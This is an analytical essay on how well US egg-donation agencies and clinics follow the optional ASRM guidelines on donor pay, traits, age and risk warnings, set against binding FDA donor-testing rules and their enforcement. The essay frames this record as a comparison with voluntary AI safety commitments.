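# Optional Guidelines in US Egg Donation and Voluntary AI Safety Commitments

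## Which egg-donation rules are optional in the United States, and why compare them with AI safety promises?

Egg donation is the transfer of eggs (oocytes) from one woman to another person who wants a child and has no usable eggs. Two sets of rules apply to it in the United States. Federal regulations administered by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cover infectious disease. Guidelines from a professional society, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), cover most other matters, including what to pay a donor, how old she should be, what to tell her about the risks and how many times she may donate. Some egg-donation businesses accept the guidelines as a condition of membership, and others are free to ignore them. Companies that build advanced AI have also made voluntary safety promises. Egg donation has had optional rules for more than twenty years, long enough to provide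 a record for comparison.

### The donation and the businesses around it

A donor usually starts by answering an advertisement, online or in a college newspaper. She gives a detailed medical and psychological history of herself and her close relatives and undergoes medical tests. If the programme accepts her, she injects herself daily with hormones that make her ovaries ripen many eggs at once, and has frequent blood tests and ultrasound scans. A physician then suctions out the eggs in an outpatient operation of 10 to 15 minutes. With fresh eggs, the process can take two to seven months from the day the donor is matched with a recipient, according to *Setting the Price of Fertility*, a law review article on donor pay; freezing the eggs shortens it, because nobody has to find the recipient first. Nearly all American donors receive money, on average $5,890 in 2009. The main acute danger is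 severe ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome, in which the ovaries overreact to the drugs and fluid leaks into the abdomen. ASRM's *Repetitive oocyte donation* (2020) puts it at 1% to 2% of cycles, and puts acute complications such as pelvic infection, internal bleeding or a twisted ovary below 0.5%. ASRM knows of no clearly documented long-term risk, but this is limited reassurance because, as it acknowledges, hardly anyone has followed repeat donors for long.

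Clinics and agencies both handle donors. A clinic is a medical practice that retrieves eggs and carries out in vitro fertilisation (IVF). An agency recruits donors and matches them with recipients but performs no medical procedures. Egg banks, which store frozen eggs for sale, may belong to either. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), whose members are medical professionals and companies, writes the guidelines through an ethics committee and a practice committee. The members of its affiliate, the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology (SART), are clinics. In *Kamakahi v. American Society for Reproductive Medicine*, an antitrust suit brought by two donors, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited SART's claim to represent over 85% of the country's IVF clinics. The law review article gives a figure of over 95%.

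These bodies differ in whom they can bind. The FDA can bind any business that does the work its regulations cover, whether or not the business agrees. SART can set terms for its members. ASRM's spokesman, Sean Tipton, admitted to Reuters, "Our ability to influence the behavior of non-members is pretty limited," in remarks repeated by the bioethics news site BioEdge. Many of those non-members are agencies. Klitzman (2016), in *Buying and selling human eggs*, an interview study of IVF providers and patients, counts hundreds of them and describes them as companies outside professional medicine that are not subject to state or federal regulation or to a professional code of conduct. This is nearly true, although California requires egg-donor advertisements to carry a warning that not every donor receives the advertised sum.

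### What federal law requires

The binding rules are in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, Part 1271, Subpart C. The government publishes the current text online as eCFR's *Donor Eligibility* (2004), and its main requirement is the donor-eligibility determination. With a few exceptions, nobody may transfer donated eggs, or embryos made from them, until a responsible person has determined from screening and testing that the donor is eligible, and has documented that determination.

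Screening means checking the donor's medical records for risk factors and clinical signs of HIV, hepatitis B and C, syphilis, and prion diseases such as Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. Testing means sending a specimen to a certified laboratory, which must use FDA-licensed, approved or cleared tests for HIV, hepatitis B and C, and syphilis. Both steps also cover chlamydia and gonorrhoea, unless the recovery method prevents infection in the genital tract from reaching the eggs. The clinic may take the specimen up to 30 days before recovering eggs, while for most other tissues it must be taken within a week of recovery. A risk factor or a positive test makes the donor ineligible, except when a positive first-line syphilis test is followed by a negative confirmatory test.

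Until the determination is complete, the eggs stay in quarantine, labelled so that staff cannot confuse them with eggs ready for release. The rule for anonymous sperm is much stricter, because a sperm bank must hold it until the donor passes a second round of tests at least six months later. A coded summary of the results, without the donor's name, accompanies the eggs. The business keeps the full records for at least ten years after the eggs are used and shows them to FDA inspectors on request.

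The rules are looser when the donor and recipient have arranged the donation between themselves, which the regulations call directed donation. A clinic may then use eggs from an ineligible donor if it labels them with a biohazard warning and the physician learns the results. A woman giving eggs to her sexually intimate partner needs no eligibility determination.

One short paragraph of the regulation, §1271.45(d), matters more than the rest for the comparison with AI. It attaches each duty to the establishment that performs the function in question. In its draft guidance, FDA's *Recommendations for Determining Eligibility of Donors of Human Cells* (2025), the agency explains that an establishment is a place of business engaged in manufacturing human cell and tissue products, and that one establishment may contract with another to do its screening or testing. It follows that an agency which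 only finds donors and introduces them has nothing in Subpart C to comply with. If it took on the screening under contract, it would take on the screening duty too. (The draft guidance, for its part, binds nobody. When the FDA writes "should" in such a document it is recommending something, and the law is in the regulation underneath.)

### What ASRM recommends

ASRM's *Financial compensation of oocyte donors* (2021), its current document on pay, gives no recommended sum or ceiling. The ethics committee holds that paying donors is justified, and that payment should reflect time, inconvenience and discomfort, not the number or quality of the eggs or their planned use. It says a programme should never make payment depend on a successful retrieval, and a woman who withdraws partway may receive part of the fee for her effort. The committee also asks that payment not be so enticing that a donor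 discounts the risks, but it does not specify what amount would be too high.

ASRM once gave specific figures for egg donors' pay. In 2000, and again in 2007, its ethics committee said that payments of $5,000 or more needed justification and that payments above $10,000 were not appropriate. The law review article reconstructs the arithmetic. Sperm donors earned $60 to $75 an hour, and an egg donor spent about 56 hours in a medical setting, which comes to $3,360 to $4,200. The committee then allowed something extra for the greater burden and risk of donating eggs. It never explained why the right allowance was the $800 to $1,640 needed to reach $5,000, or why the ceiling was $10,000. ASRM later dropped both figures to settle the antitrust suit.

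A second, less noticed change concerns trait-based payment, the practice of paying more for a degree, an ethnicity or a record of successful donation. The 2000 report ruled this out by opposing pay that varies with "the donor's ethnic or other personal characteristics", but the 2021 opinion has no such rule. The committee still worries that high pay for women with particular characteristics makes eggs look like commodities, and it notes that some people find the eugenic overtones troubling. Anyone who measures agencies against "the ASRM guidelines" therefore has to say which edition they mean.

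The 2021 edition of ASRM's opinion on pay is still current in 2026. ASRM's *Ethics Committee Document PDFs* lists the opinions in force, including several from 2025 and 2026, but no newer one on pay. ASRM's *Practice Committee Document PDFs* still lists the 2020 opinion on repeat donation and the 2024 guidance on gamete donation.

ASRM (2024) asks for donors of legal age, "preferably" between 21 and 34. A woman under 21 should have a psychological evaluation, after which the decision is made case by case, so an eighteen-year-old can donate without anyone breaching the guidelines. On risk, programmes should tell donors about the drugs, monitoring and retrieval, and about hyperstimulation in particular. ASRM strongly recommends counselling by a mental health professional. It also wants the clinic to make sure that either the donor has medical insurance or the practice has a policy to cover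 complications. The 2021 opinion explicitly extends the duty of disclosure to agencies, and under it any advertisement that mentions money should also mention risks and burdens.

ASRM's 2020 opinion bases its six-cycle limit on repeat donation on cumulative risk. If each cycle carries a chance *p* of a serious complication, and the cycles are independent, the chance of at least one in six cycles is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶. Adding ASRM's figures for hyperstimulation and acute complications gives a *p* of roughly 1.5% to 2.5%, or about 9% to 14% over six cycles. ASRM's own range is slightly lower, at 8% to 13%, which is consistent with its 0.5% figure for acute complications being an upper bound. But the formula gives no particular reason to stop at six. The risk is already 6% to 10% after four cycles, and a newer drug for triggering the final ripening of the eggs has sharply reduced hyperstimulation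 in donors. ASRM adds that a donor may one day need fertility treatment herself, and that too many donations raise the odds of half-siblings meeting unawares. Six is a prudent limit, but the committee admits that it has no definitive data to support it.

The wording of the limit changes from one document to the next. In the 2020 opinion, it "may be reasonable and prudent" to stop at six. In the 2021 opinion, programmes "may wish to limit" repeat donation, but the sentence gives no number. By 2024 ASRM was using "should" without a qualifier. Both the 2020 and 2021 opinions end with the notice that they are "not intended to be the only approved standard of practice", so a clinic that promises to follow guidelines like these keeps fairly wide discretion.

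### Whom each layer protects

ASRM observes that the FDA's determination focuses on infectious risk. A virus can pass from the donor's tissue to the recipient, and perhaps on to the child, and Subpart C exists to stop that transmission. The donor may benefit from learning through the tests that she is infected, but Subpart C contains nothing on hyperstimulation, the number of cycles she has been through or what a recruiter told her.

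So most of the protection for the egg donor is optional. A clinic could meet every federal donor-eligibility requirement while retrieving eggs from the same nineteen-year-old for the tenth time. A donor's physician does owe her the same professional duties as any other patient, and states can pass their own laws, as California has on advertisements for donors. Some optional rules also protect the child. For example, ASRM recommends genetic screening of donors, but the FDA does not require it.

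### Who has agreed to what

Clinics that join SART must agree to follow the ASRM guidelines as a set. This commitment carries some weight because a clinic that broke it would risk losing a membership that most of its competitors hold. Monitoring contributes less, since SART collects data on the use of donor eggs but, as ASRM noted in 2021, does not ask clinics to report what they pay donors. Clinics outside SART have made no such agreement, but FDA rules still apply to them.

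Agencies listed by SART are bound by a promise to follow the guidelines on pay. In May 2005 SART wrote to independent agencies that it expected those serving its member clinics to abide by the guidelines. It asked them to sign an agreement and to tell the clinics they worked with. In return, *Setting the Price of Fertility* recounts, SART posted the names of compliant agencies on its website and gave them to two consumer organisations, RESOLVE and the American Fertility Association. A second letter, in February 2006, warned that the penalty for not following the guidelines was removal from the list, which meant losing free advertising.

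It is unclear whether the list still exists. In 2015, the District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that SART had provided one "at least at times". In 2016, Klitzman described the arrangement as still operating, with the list on ASRM's website. The 2021 pay opinion addresses agencies repeatedly but does not mention a list. If it still exists, its terms must have changed, because the 2005 agreement was about pay and ASRM has since agreed not to recommend dollar amounts. The Society for Ethics in Egg Donation and Surrogacy (SEEDS) offers agencies another voluntary scheme, set out in its *Standards & Guidelines* (2025).

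Unlisted agencies have made no promises to ASRM or SART, and if they only recruit and match donors, they have no duties under Subpart C either. Any restraint on them comes from clinics, because agencies cannot retrieve eggs themselves. ASRM wants donors from agencies to go through the same disclosure and counselling as a clinic's own recruits. It also considers it ethical for a clinic to turn a donor away if it thinks the agency's payment has compromised her free choice, but the guidelines do not require the clinic to do so.

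In AI, the comparable businesses are frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary commitment here means a public promise that a firm was free not to make and that no law obliges it to keep. Some of these promises take the form of a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards they require. A developer that makes such a commitment is roughly like a listed agency, risking its reputation but little else, and one that declines is like an unlisted agency. SART's clinics are a weaker comparison because they accepted the guidelines as part of a membership they had other reasons to want. The comparison raises the question of whether optional adherence produces compliance or whether careless businesses simply don't sign up.

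## Do agencies and clinics that accept the guidelines follow them?

Researchers have checked egg-donor recruitment against ASRM's guidelines several times since 2006, nearly always by reading advertisements and websites. Most of the evidence dates from 2006 to 2010, when ASRM still had its payment thresholds of $5,000 and $10,000 and its rule against trait-based payment. ASRM already recommended that donors be at least 21 and that any advertisement naming a sum also mention the risks.

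The best-known audit groups SART's member clinics and the listed agencies together as "approved" businesses, which makes its main result look stronger than it is.

### Pay above the limits

Luk and Petrozza (2008) audited the websites of 66 egg-donation and surrogacy agencies, all from the public list of agencies that had signed. *Egg Donation Brokers* (Holwell, Keehn and colleagues, 2014) reports that 10 of the 66 paid for traits and three, fewer than one in twenty, openly offered inappropriately high pay. No other audit found signatories complying so well, but this one could not detect high fees that agencies kept off their websites. According to Holwell and colleagues, ASRM, which wrote the guidelines, had never formally verified that any of the agencies complied.

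Compliance looked worse in college newspapers. For *Self-Regulation, Compensation, and the Ethical Recruitment of Oocyte Donors*, Levine (2010) asked 975 student newspapers in April 2006 for two recent issues each. Of the 366 that replied, 63 carried advertisements for egg donors. Levine analysed 105 advertisements, after excluding about twenty that named no sum. Fifty-three offered $5,000 or less, 28 offered between $5,000 and $10,000, and 24 (23%) offered more than $10,000. Agencies placed all 24. Three were the same advertisement, in the Harvard, Princeton and Yale papers, offering $35,000 to an attractive, athletic woman under 29 with high marks. Another, at Brown, offered $50,000.

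The 28 advertisements in the middle band are hard to classify, because ASRM never explained what would justify paying more than $5,000. The 24 in the top band clearly broke the guideline. But Levine did not sort the agencies by whether they had signed SART's agreement, so some or all of the 24 may have come from businesses that had never promised to follow it. The sampling also helps to explain why Levine's figure is so much higher than Luk and Petrozza's. An agency's website usually gives its standard fee, while an advertisement in the *Harvard Crimson* may be placed to find one donor for one wealthy couple. Levine also counted an advertisement once for each campus where it ran.

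Holwell and colleagues offer a third measure, from websites they examined in June 2010. They report that 37% of agencies and 18% of clinics set their minimum payment above $5,000. The clinic figure is too low because it is a percentage of all 77 clinics in the sample, including 26 that stated no payment. Without those 26, the comparison is 14 of 51 clinics (27%) with 19 of 50 agencies (38%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

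ASRM dropped the dollar figures from its guidelines in 2016, before the latest audit. That audit, *Informed consent and coercion in recruitment advertisements for oocyte donors* (Lake, Berzansky and colleagues, 2024), covered 103 advertisements from Google, Craigslist, Facebook and Instagram that were active in 2020. Of these, 44 were from clinics and other medical programmes and 59 were from agencies. Among the 95 that stated a payment, 48 offered more than $10,000. These were 36 of the 54 agency advertisements (67%) and 12 of the 41 from medical programmes (29%).

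Lake and colleagues count high pay among the agencies' violations of ASRM's guidelines, but in 2020 the guidelines no longer set a limit on pay. Their numbers are more useful as a rough picture of what happened after the limit was removed. No clinic in Levine's sample offered more than $10,000, but fourteen years later more than a quarter of the clinics in Lake's sample did. This is only weak evidence that the old limit had restrained clinics, because general prices had also risen by more than a quarter and online advertisements are not directly comparable with those in student newspapers.

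### Pay for traits

The rule against trait-based payment is a better test of compliance than the dollar limits, because a business can break it at any price. Levine tested it indirectly by regressing the payment offered in each advertisement on the average SAT (college entrance test) score of new students at the college where it ran. He controlled for the type of advertiser, the state's demand for IVF, and any stated requirements about looks or ethnicity. Each additional 100 SAT points was associated with an offer $2,350 higher.

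He then let the effect of SAT scores differ between advertisers. In dollars per SAT point, the estimate was −7.2 + 26.5*A* + 38.5*C*, where *A* is 1 if an agency placed the advertisement and *C* is 1 if it sought a donor for one particular couple. An extra 100 SAT points were therefore worth $1,930 in an agency's general advertisement, $3,130 in an advertisement placed by a couple without an agency, and $5,780 in one placed by an agency for a couple. For a clinic's general advertisement, the estimate was slightly negative but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

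Levine suggests that clinics' obligation to follow the guidelines may explain the difference, but clinics placed only about 21 of the 105 advertisements, too few to say with confidence that they ignored SAT scores. The regression also uses the college's average score, not the donor's. Students at selective colleges may have better-paid ways to spend their time, so advertisers would have to offer them more even if they did not care about test scores. Clinics' offers did not show this pattern, however, which weakens that explanation. Overall, agencies and couples do appear to be paying for perceived intelligence, especially as 21 of the 105 advertisements specified a minimum SAT score.

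Keehn, Holwell and colleagues (2012), in *Recruiting egg donors online*, tested the rule directly. In June 2010 they searched Google for "egg donation", as a prospective donor might, and added the clinics and agencies listed on the ASRM and SART websites and in one large health directory. This gave them 414 sites. They took every second one, and two coders read each site independently and settled their differences by discussion. Of the 194 that belonged to clinics or agencies, 128 recruited donors online, and 102 of those displayed a payment. (Holwell and colleagues' paper comes from the same search but uses all 128.)

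Of the 102 sites, 35 (34%) explicitly advertised higher pay for certain traits. Another 15 called some traits "preferred" or "in demand" without linking them to pay, and 52 mentioned no traits. Keehn and colleagues count the 15 as violating the intent of the guidelines, which brings the share of sites in violation to 49%. That seems harsh, because the guideline was about what pay should depend on, and a site that says it is short of Japanese donors has not said it will pay them more.

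Of the 35 sites that paid more for particular traits, 32 did so for a record of successful donation, sometimes adding $500 for each earlier success. Nine sites paid more for education, six for ethnicity, six for creative or athletic ability, two for looks and one for test scores. Most trait-based payment in this sample was therefore a bonus for experienced donors, and only a small minority of sites openly paid more for the qualities that prompt worries about eugenics. The bonus still broke the rule, which explicitly barred pay that depended on earlier outcomes. Keehn and colleagues acknowledge a medical case for using a donor whose ovaries have already responded safely to the drugs, but they also point out that the bonus rewards a woman for going through the procedure again, when ASRM wanted her to stop at six cycles.

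Clinics may pay for traits more often than their websites indicate. Only five of the 51 clinic websites mentioned paying for traits. But in an April 2006 survey of SART's member clinics, which Levine cites, one clinic in five said that pay could vary with characteristics such as ethnicity or fertility history. These clinics were reporting a probable breach of their membership terms in a survey carried out for the body that set those terms, so they seem to have had little reason to exaggerate.

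### Does approval by ASRM or SART make a difference?

Keehn and colleagues also recorded whether each site had ASRM or SART approval, which meant SART membership for a clinic and a place on the list for an agency. The counts below are theirs.

| Websites | Total | Pay more for traits | Call traits "preferred" only | Mention no traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 78 | 20 (26%) | 11 | 47 |
| Not approved | 24 | 15 (62.5%) | 4 | 5 |
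| Agencies | 51 | 30 (59%) | 9 | 12 |
| Clinics | 51 | 5 (10%) | 6 | 40 |

In the paper, the odds of paying for traits were 7.05 times as high at unapproved sites as at approved ones. This odds ratio excludes sites that only called traits "preferred". Among unapproved sites, 15 paid for traits and 5 did not mention them, which gives odds of 3 to 1. Among approved sites, 20 paid for traits and 47 did not mention them, which gives odds of about 0.43 to 1. The odds ratio is therefore (15 × 47) / (5 × 20) = 7.05. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2.26 to 22.03.

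An odds ratio of 7 makes the difference sound larger than most readers would judge from the percentages. Unapproved sites were about 2.4 times as likely to pay for traits (62.5% against 26%). The odds ratio falls to 4.8 if the sites that only stated a preference are included again as non-payers. This is still the strongest evidence in the literature that sites that accept the guidelines are more likely to follow them.

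However, comparing approved with unapproved sites largely means comparing clinics with agencies. Nearly all clinics belonged to SART, and hardly any advertised trait-based payment. Most unapproved sites were agencies, and most agencies advertised such payment whether or not they were approved.

The published counts are just detailed enough to separate agencies from clinics. Neither paper does this, so the calculations from here to the end of the second table are mine. Holwell and colleagues report that 30 of their 51 agencies were on the list and 21 were not. Keehn and colleagues also have 51 agencies, from the same search, so I assume that 21 of theirs were unlisted too. The true number may be slightly different, because the two papers' counts of agencies that displayed a payment differ by one, but moving one agency changes the percentages by only a few points. On this assumption, the 24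 unapproved sites are 21 agencies and 3 clinics, and the 78 approved sites are 30 agencies and 48 clinics.

If approval had no effect, and 59% of agencies and 10% of clinics paid for traits in both groups, the mix of agencies and clinics alone would have produced trait-based payment on 53% of unapproved sites and 29% of approved ones. The actual figures were 62.5% and 26%, so the difference in mix would account for about two-thirds of the gap.

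The 15 unapproved sites that paid for traits could include anywhere from none to all three of the unapproved clinics, and that count determines the remaining numbers.

| Unapproved clinics paying for traits | Unlisted agencies paying | Listed agencies paying | Member clinics paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 15 of 21 (71%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| 1 of 3 | 14 of 21 (67%) | 16 of 30 (53%) | 4 of 48 (8%) |
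| 2 of 3 | 13 of 21 (62%) | 17 of 30 (57%) | 3 of 48 (6%) |
| 3 of 3 | 12 of 21 (57%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 2 of 48 (4%) |

Among agencies alone, listed ones may have done 21 percentage points better than unlisted ones (the top row) or 3 points worse (the bottom row). The top row is more likely, because the bottom row requires all three unapproved clinics to have advertised trait-based payment, when only two of the other 48 clinics did. So agencies that signed probably did behave somewhat better. But in a sample of 51 agencies, even the 21-point gap could be due to chance (a chi-squared test gives a *p*-value of about 0.13). Geography may also explain some of the gap, since two-thirds of the sites on the West Coast paid for traits, compared with 16% of those in the other regions.

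Even if the gap is real, it doesn't show that signing changed anyone's conduct, because an agency that had never paid for traits could sign without changing anything. Testing whether signing had an effect would require comparing the same agencies before and after they signed, and none of these studies did that.

The rate of violations among listed agencies matters more than the gap between listed and unlisted ones. In every row of the table, at least half of the listed agencies advertised a kind of payment that they had agreed not to make. These advertisements were easy to find on public websites, yet the agencies were still on the list when the researchers looked, despite SART's threat of removal. Luk and Petrozza's much lower figure of 10 in 66 is somewhat reassuring, but their sample included surrogacy agencies, while the agencies in Keehn and colleagues' sample had all published their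 fees.

By the same calculation, 4% to 10% of member clinics' sites offered payment for traits. These clinics had accepted the same rule as the listed agencies but broke it far less often, at least in public. One possible reason is that ASRM watched them more closely. Grens, who covered the findings for Reuters Health in 2012, reports that ASRM spokesman Tipton said the society continually checks on its members and asks those who stray to change or risk losing their standing. Of some agencies, he said "we don't know how to impact their behavior." Clinics may also have had less use for trait-based payment. Holwell and colleagues found that 86% of the clinics that stated a payment offered every donor the same flat fee, while 78% of agencies gave a range. Clinics earn their money from treatment, whereas agencies earn theirs by finding the donor a couple wants and lose business if another agency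 finds her first.

### Websites that cite the guidelines

A prospective donor might take comfort from a website that mentions ASRM's guidelines on pay. On the evidence of 2010 she should not have. Of the 27 sites that cited the guidelines, 17 (63%) paid more for traits. Of the 75 that did not, 18 (24%) did. The counts give an odds ratio of (17 × 46) / (6 × 18), or 7.24. (The paper prints 7.14, apparently because someone rounded the inverse to 0.14 and then turned it over.)

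Keehn and colleagues explain this by noting that the sites often quoted only the range ASRM would accept with a justification, $5,000 to $10,000, and left out the passage a few lines away that opposes paying more for particular traits. An agency offering $8,000 could thus cite a professional society that appeared to endorse the sum, while paying an extra $1,000 for a degree against the same society's advice. Keehn and colleagues think such sites may gain credibility by quoting the part of the guidelines they follow.

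Most of the difference has a less sinister explanation. Agencies discuss pay more than clinics do, so they have more occasion to mention a guideline about it. Of the 27 sites that cited the guidelines, 26 belonged to agencies and one to a clinic. All but one of the 51 agencies in Holwell and colleagues' sample stated a payment, while a third of the clinics stated none. The agencies' payments were mostly ranges, which need more explanation than a flat fee. Holwell and colleagues add that agencies may cite the guidelines to look responsible, whereas doctors may feel no need to because people already expect them to follow professional standards.

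Excluding clinics leaves little difference between the agencies that cited the ASRM guidelines and those that did not. Among the 26 agencies that cited them, 16 or 17 (62% to 65%) paid for traits, depending on whether the one clinic did. Among the 25 that did not, 13 or 14 (52% to 56%) paid for traits. Chance could easily produce a gap of roughly 6 to 13 points in groups this small, so it would be wrong to say that agencies that cited the guidelines were markedly worse than the others, but they were no better. An agency could quote the guidelines for free, and a donor or couple choosing between agencies could not tell from the quotation whether the agency followed them.

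### Donor age and risk warnings

The audits found that many recruiters accept women under 21. Of the 95 sites in Keehn and colleagues' sample that gave a minimum age, 39 (41%) set it between 18 and 20. In Holwell and colleagues' larger sample, 22 of 48 agencies (46%) and 23 of 66 clinics (35%) accepted women under 21, a difference that was not statistically significant. According to Lake and colleagues' summary, Alberta, Berry and Levine (2013) found minimum ages below 21 in more than half of the newspaper and Craigslist advertisements they surveyed. The figure was highest in the 2020 advertisements that Lake and colleagues studied. Of the 89 that stated an age, 58 (65%) recruited women under 21, including 21 of the 37 from medical programmes.

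These figures don't establish how often the guidelines were violated, though some of the researchers read them that way. The exception for younger women who have had an evaluation already existed in 2012, as Grens reports, and the advertisements don't show whether the evaluation takes place. The figures are better evidence of how such a flexible recommendation is used in practice. Clinics that had agreed to follow the guidelines used that flexibility almost as freely as agencies did.

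The rule on risk was firmer, and compliance was poor almost everywhere. All 102 of Keehn and colleagues' sites displayed a payment, so all should have mentioned risks. But 57 (56%) mentioned no short-term risk, not even ovarian hyperstimulation, 79 (77%) left out emotional or psychological risks, and 94 (92%) did not acknowledge any possible risk to the donor's future fertility. Compliance was worse on Craigslist, where Alberta-Sherer, in *We Need to Talk About Egg Donor Ads*, recalls finding the word "risk" in only 16% of the advertisements that named a sum.

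Across all 128 recruiting sites, 53% of agencies discussed short-term risks, compared with 27% of clinics. Holwell and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. Clinics prescribe the drugs and carry out the retrieval, so they expect to explain the risks in person. They also advertise a payment less often, so the rule less often applies to them. The second reason can be tested on the 102 sites that advertised a payment. Of these, 45 mentioned short-term risks, and at most 27 of those were agencies. That leaves 18 or 19 of the 51 clinics, or about 36%, which is still a lower rate than the agencies'.

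Ten years later the order was the same, although the difference was not statistically significant: 41% of agencies' advertisements mentioned some risk, against 30% of those from medical programmes. Klitzman cites figures from Craigslist that point the same way, with 81% of agencies' advertisements out of line with ASRM's guidelines, 96% of clinics', and 85% of those from advertisers registered with SART. (These may well be the same advertisements that Alberta-Sherer studied.)

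This makes it hard to rank clinics above agencies on overall compliance. Clinics mostly followed the rule about traits, which suited businesses that already paid every donor the same. But they mostly broke the rule about risks, which would have required them to add a sentence to a web page and might have put off some applicants. Of the 35 sites that paid for traits, 19 discussed short-term risks, compared with 21 of the 52 that mentioned no traits. A business that broke one of ASRM's rules was not especially likely to break another, so an audit of a single rule is a poor guide to compliance with the rest.

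### What advertisements leave out

Agencies may have paid donors more or less than they advertised. Levine raises the possibility that some of the most generous offers were bait, meant to fill an agency's database with hopeful students who would later be offered less. Follow-up studies lend this some support, since they found few donors who had received very high pay. But agency employees had confirmed that payments of $35,000 and $50,000 did sometimes happen. If the offers were bait, the agencies paid less than their advertisements suggest, but they also misled donors about the pay.

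Risk disclosure has a similar gap. A woman who sees no warning on a website will presumably hear one from a doctor before she takes any drugs. Lake and colleagues read only the first page of each advertisement, so they would have missed a warning one click further on. They argue, as do Keehn and colleagues, that first impressions matter because a woman who has already filled in the forms and imagined spending the money may not give much weight to a risk she learns about afterwards. That is plausible, but none of these audits measured what donors later understood or decided.

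Advertisements cannot show whether agencies and clinics follow some of the guidelines. The clearest example is the limit of six cycles, which arguably does the most to protect the donor's physical health. The closest evidence comes from Klitzman's interviews with 27 IVF providers and 10 patients, who described agencies that varied widely in quality. Some screened donors minimally, and clinicians often repeated the assessment themselves. Some agencies did not adequately track how many times a woman had donated, or did not pass the records on to the clinic. Because the interviewees were volunteers, the interviews cannot show how common this was. But a clinic can enforce the limit only if it knows how many cycles a donor has already completed. If the agency has not kept count, the clinic has to ask the donor, who may lose several thousand dollars by answering truthfully.

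## Do binding rules do better?

An FDA inspector can find out whether a clinic tested a donor for HIV before using her eggs, because federal law requires the clinic to keep the records and produce them on request. An advertisement would not reveal this. The inspector has this access because the rule binds clinics whether or not they agree to it. But a binding rule does not guarantee inspections, or penalties for violations. The FDA's donor rules come with both. California's law on egg-donor advertisements sets up no inspections and hardly any penalty, and a 1992 federal law on clinics' success rates provides for audits but no fine.

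### How the FDA enforces its donor rules

A business that recovers, tests or stores donor eggs must register with the FDA and update its registration every year. The agency uses registration to identify these businesses, but registration is not a licence or an endorsement. Inspectors may then visit, with or without notice, as often as the agency chooses.

At the end of a visit, the inspectors give the clinic a written list of their observations, on Form FDA-483, and discuss it with a member of staff. The clinic can respond with a plan to correct the problems. If the FDA considers the violations significant, it may send the medical director a warning letter and publish it online. The clinic then has 15 working days to explain what it has corrected, with supporting documents, or to argue that it has not broken the law.

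The clinic must quarantine any eggs or sperm from a donor it failed to screen or test properly. To use them, it has to ask the FDA for an exemption, explain why it needs one and wait for approval. Embryos are easier to release, because the clinic only has to label them with the prescribed warnings.

If a clinic still does not comply, the FDA can order it to stop handling donor tissue until it does. The four warning letters discussed below contain no such order and no fine. In each, the agency warns that it may take "regulatory action" without further notice.

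### The Louisville Reproductive Center

FDA's *Louisville Reproductive Center* (2026), a warning letter to a Kentucky clinic, shows how long enforcement can take. The FDA first cited the clinic on April 8, 2021. Four days later, the clinic promised to retrain its staff on the summary of records, a form that details every test a sperm donor needs. Inspectors came in April 2025 and found the same violations.

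On July 12, 2024, the clinic had passed sperm as coming from an "eligible" donor without all the required tests. (The FDA blacks out donors' identities, so there may have been more than one.) The clinic had left out the nucleic acid tests for HIV and hepatitis, which look for a virus's genetic material and can detect a recent infection before antibodies appear. The letter does not accuse the clinic of skipping HIV and hepatitis tests altogether. The clinic had also failed to test for West Nile virus and for two viruses that infect white blood cells.

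The donor questionnaire also had gaps. It asked whether a donor had recently been in jail, but not about prison or juvenile detention. It did not ask about a diagnosis of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, or about stays totalling six months or more on American military bases in Europe, which the FDA treats as a risk factor for the disease. Some of these omissions look minor compared with a missing HIV test, but the clinic's written procedures also left out steps for deciding whether a donor was eligible, which suggests that the problem went beyond one badly drafted form.

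On May 1, 2025, three days after the inspection ended, the clinic wrote to the FDA and again promised to retrain its staff. In a reply dated January 23, 2026, the FDA wrote, "You made this commitment previously and failed to honor it," and judged the response inadequate.

Nearly five years passed between the first citation and the warning letter, and for four of them the FDA seems to have relied on the clinic's word, since the letter mentions no visit in that time. The testing faults concerned sperm, but the same part of the regulations covers eggs, and nothing in the letter suggests that the FDA would monitor a clinic's egg donors more closely. The letter doesn't report any infections either. The rules exist to prevent a rare event, so a clinic can break them for years before anyone is harmed, and its staff may come to see the missing tests as paperwork.

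### Faults that recur at other clinics

Three other letters show similar lapses with egg donors. The most serious are in FDA's *InVia Fertility Specialists, PLLC* (2025), addressed to a clinic in Illinois. Between January 2023 and November 2024, the clinic failed to determine and document the eligibility of about ten egg donors, six of them anonymous. It fertilised their eggs and transferred the embryos to recipients. It had skipped required tests for HIV and hepatitis B and C on one anonymous donor. The inspectors arrived after the transfers, too late for quarantine to protect the recipients.

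FDA's *Green Valley Fertility Partners* (2025) reports that staff at a Nevada clinic recorded an egg donor's West Nile result as negative on June 6, 2024, although the laboratory report of that date listed no West Nile test. The FDA requires this test for eggs recovered from June to October. The clinic had also put anonymous donors' names and birthdates on records that travel with the eggs, a breach that affects donors more than recipients.

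FDA's *Conceive Fertility Center* (2026) reports that a Dallas clinic used an incomplete questionnaire for about 180 donors, including 101 egg donors, over three and a half years. The clinic also declared two egg donors eligible two days before their test results arrived.

All four clinics had repeated at least one fault from an earlier inspection or citation.

| Clinic | Earlier finding | Latest inspection | Warning letter | Repeated fault |
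|---|---|---|---|---|
| InVia | September 2022 | January–February 2025 | June 2025 | Two, not identified in the letter |
| Green Valley | April 2022 | May 2025 | December 2025 | Missing West Nile test |
| Louisville | April 2021 | April 2025 | January 2026 | Incomplete testing of sperm donors |
| Conceive | October 2021 | June 2025 | January 2026 | Incomplete written procedures |

These letters are a selected sample, so they can't be used to estimate a compliance rate. The FDA sends one only when it has found significant violations, so clinics that pass inspection never appear. Repeated violations may also make a letter more likely, which would help explain why all four clinics had them. Calculating a rate would require the results of all inspections of egg and sperm establishments. The letters do show that some clinics break a binding rule again after a federal inspector has told them about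 the violation.

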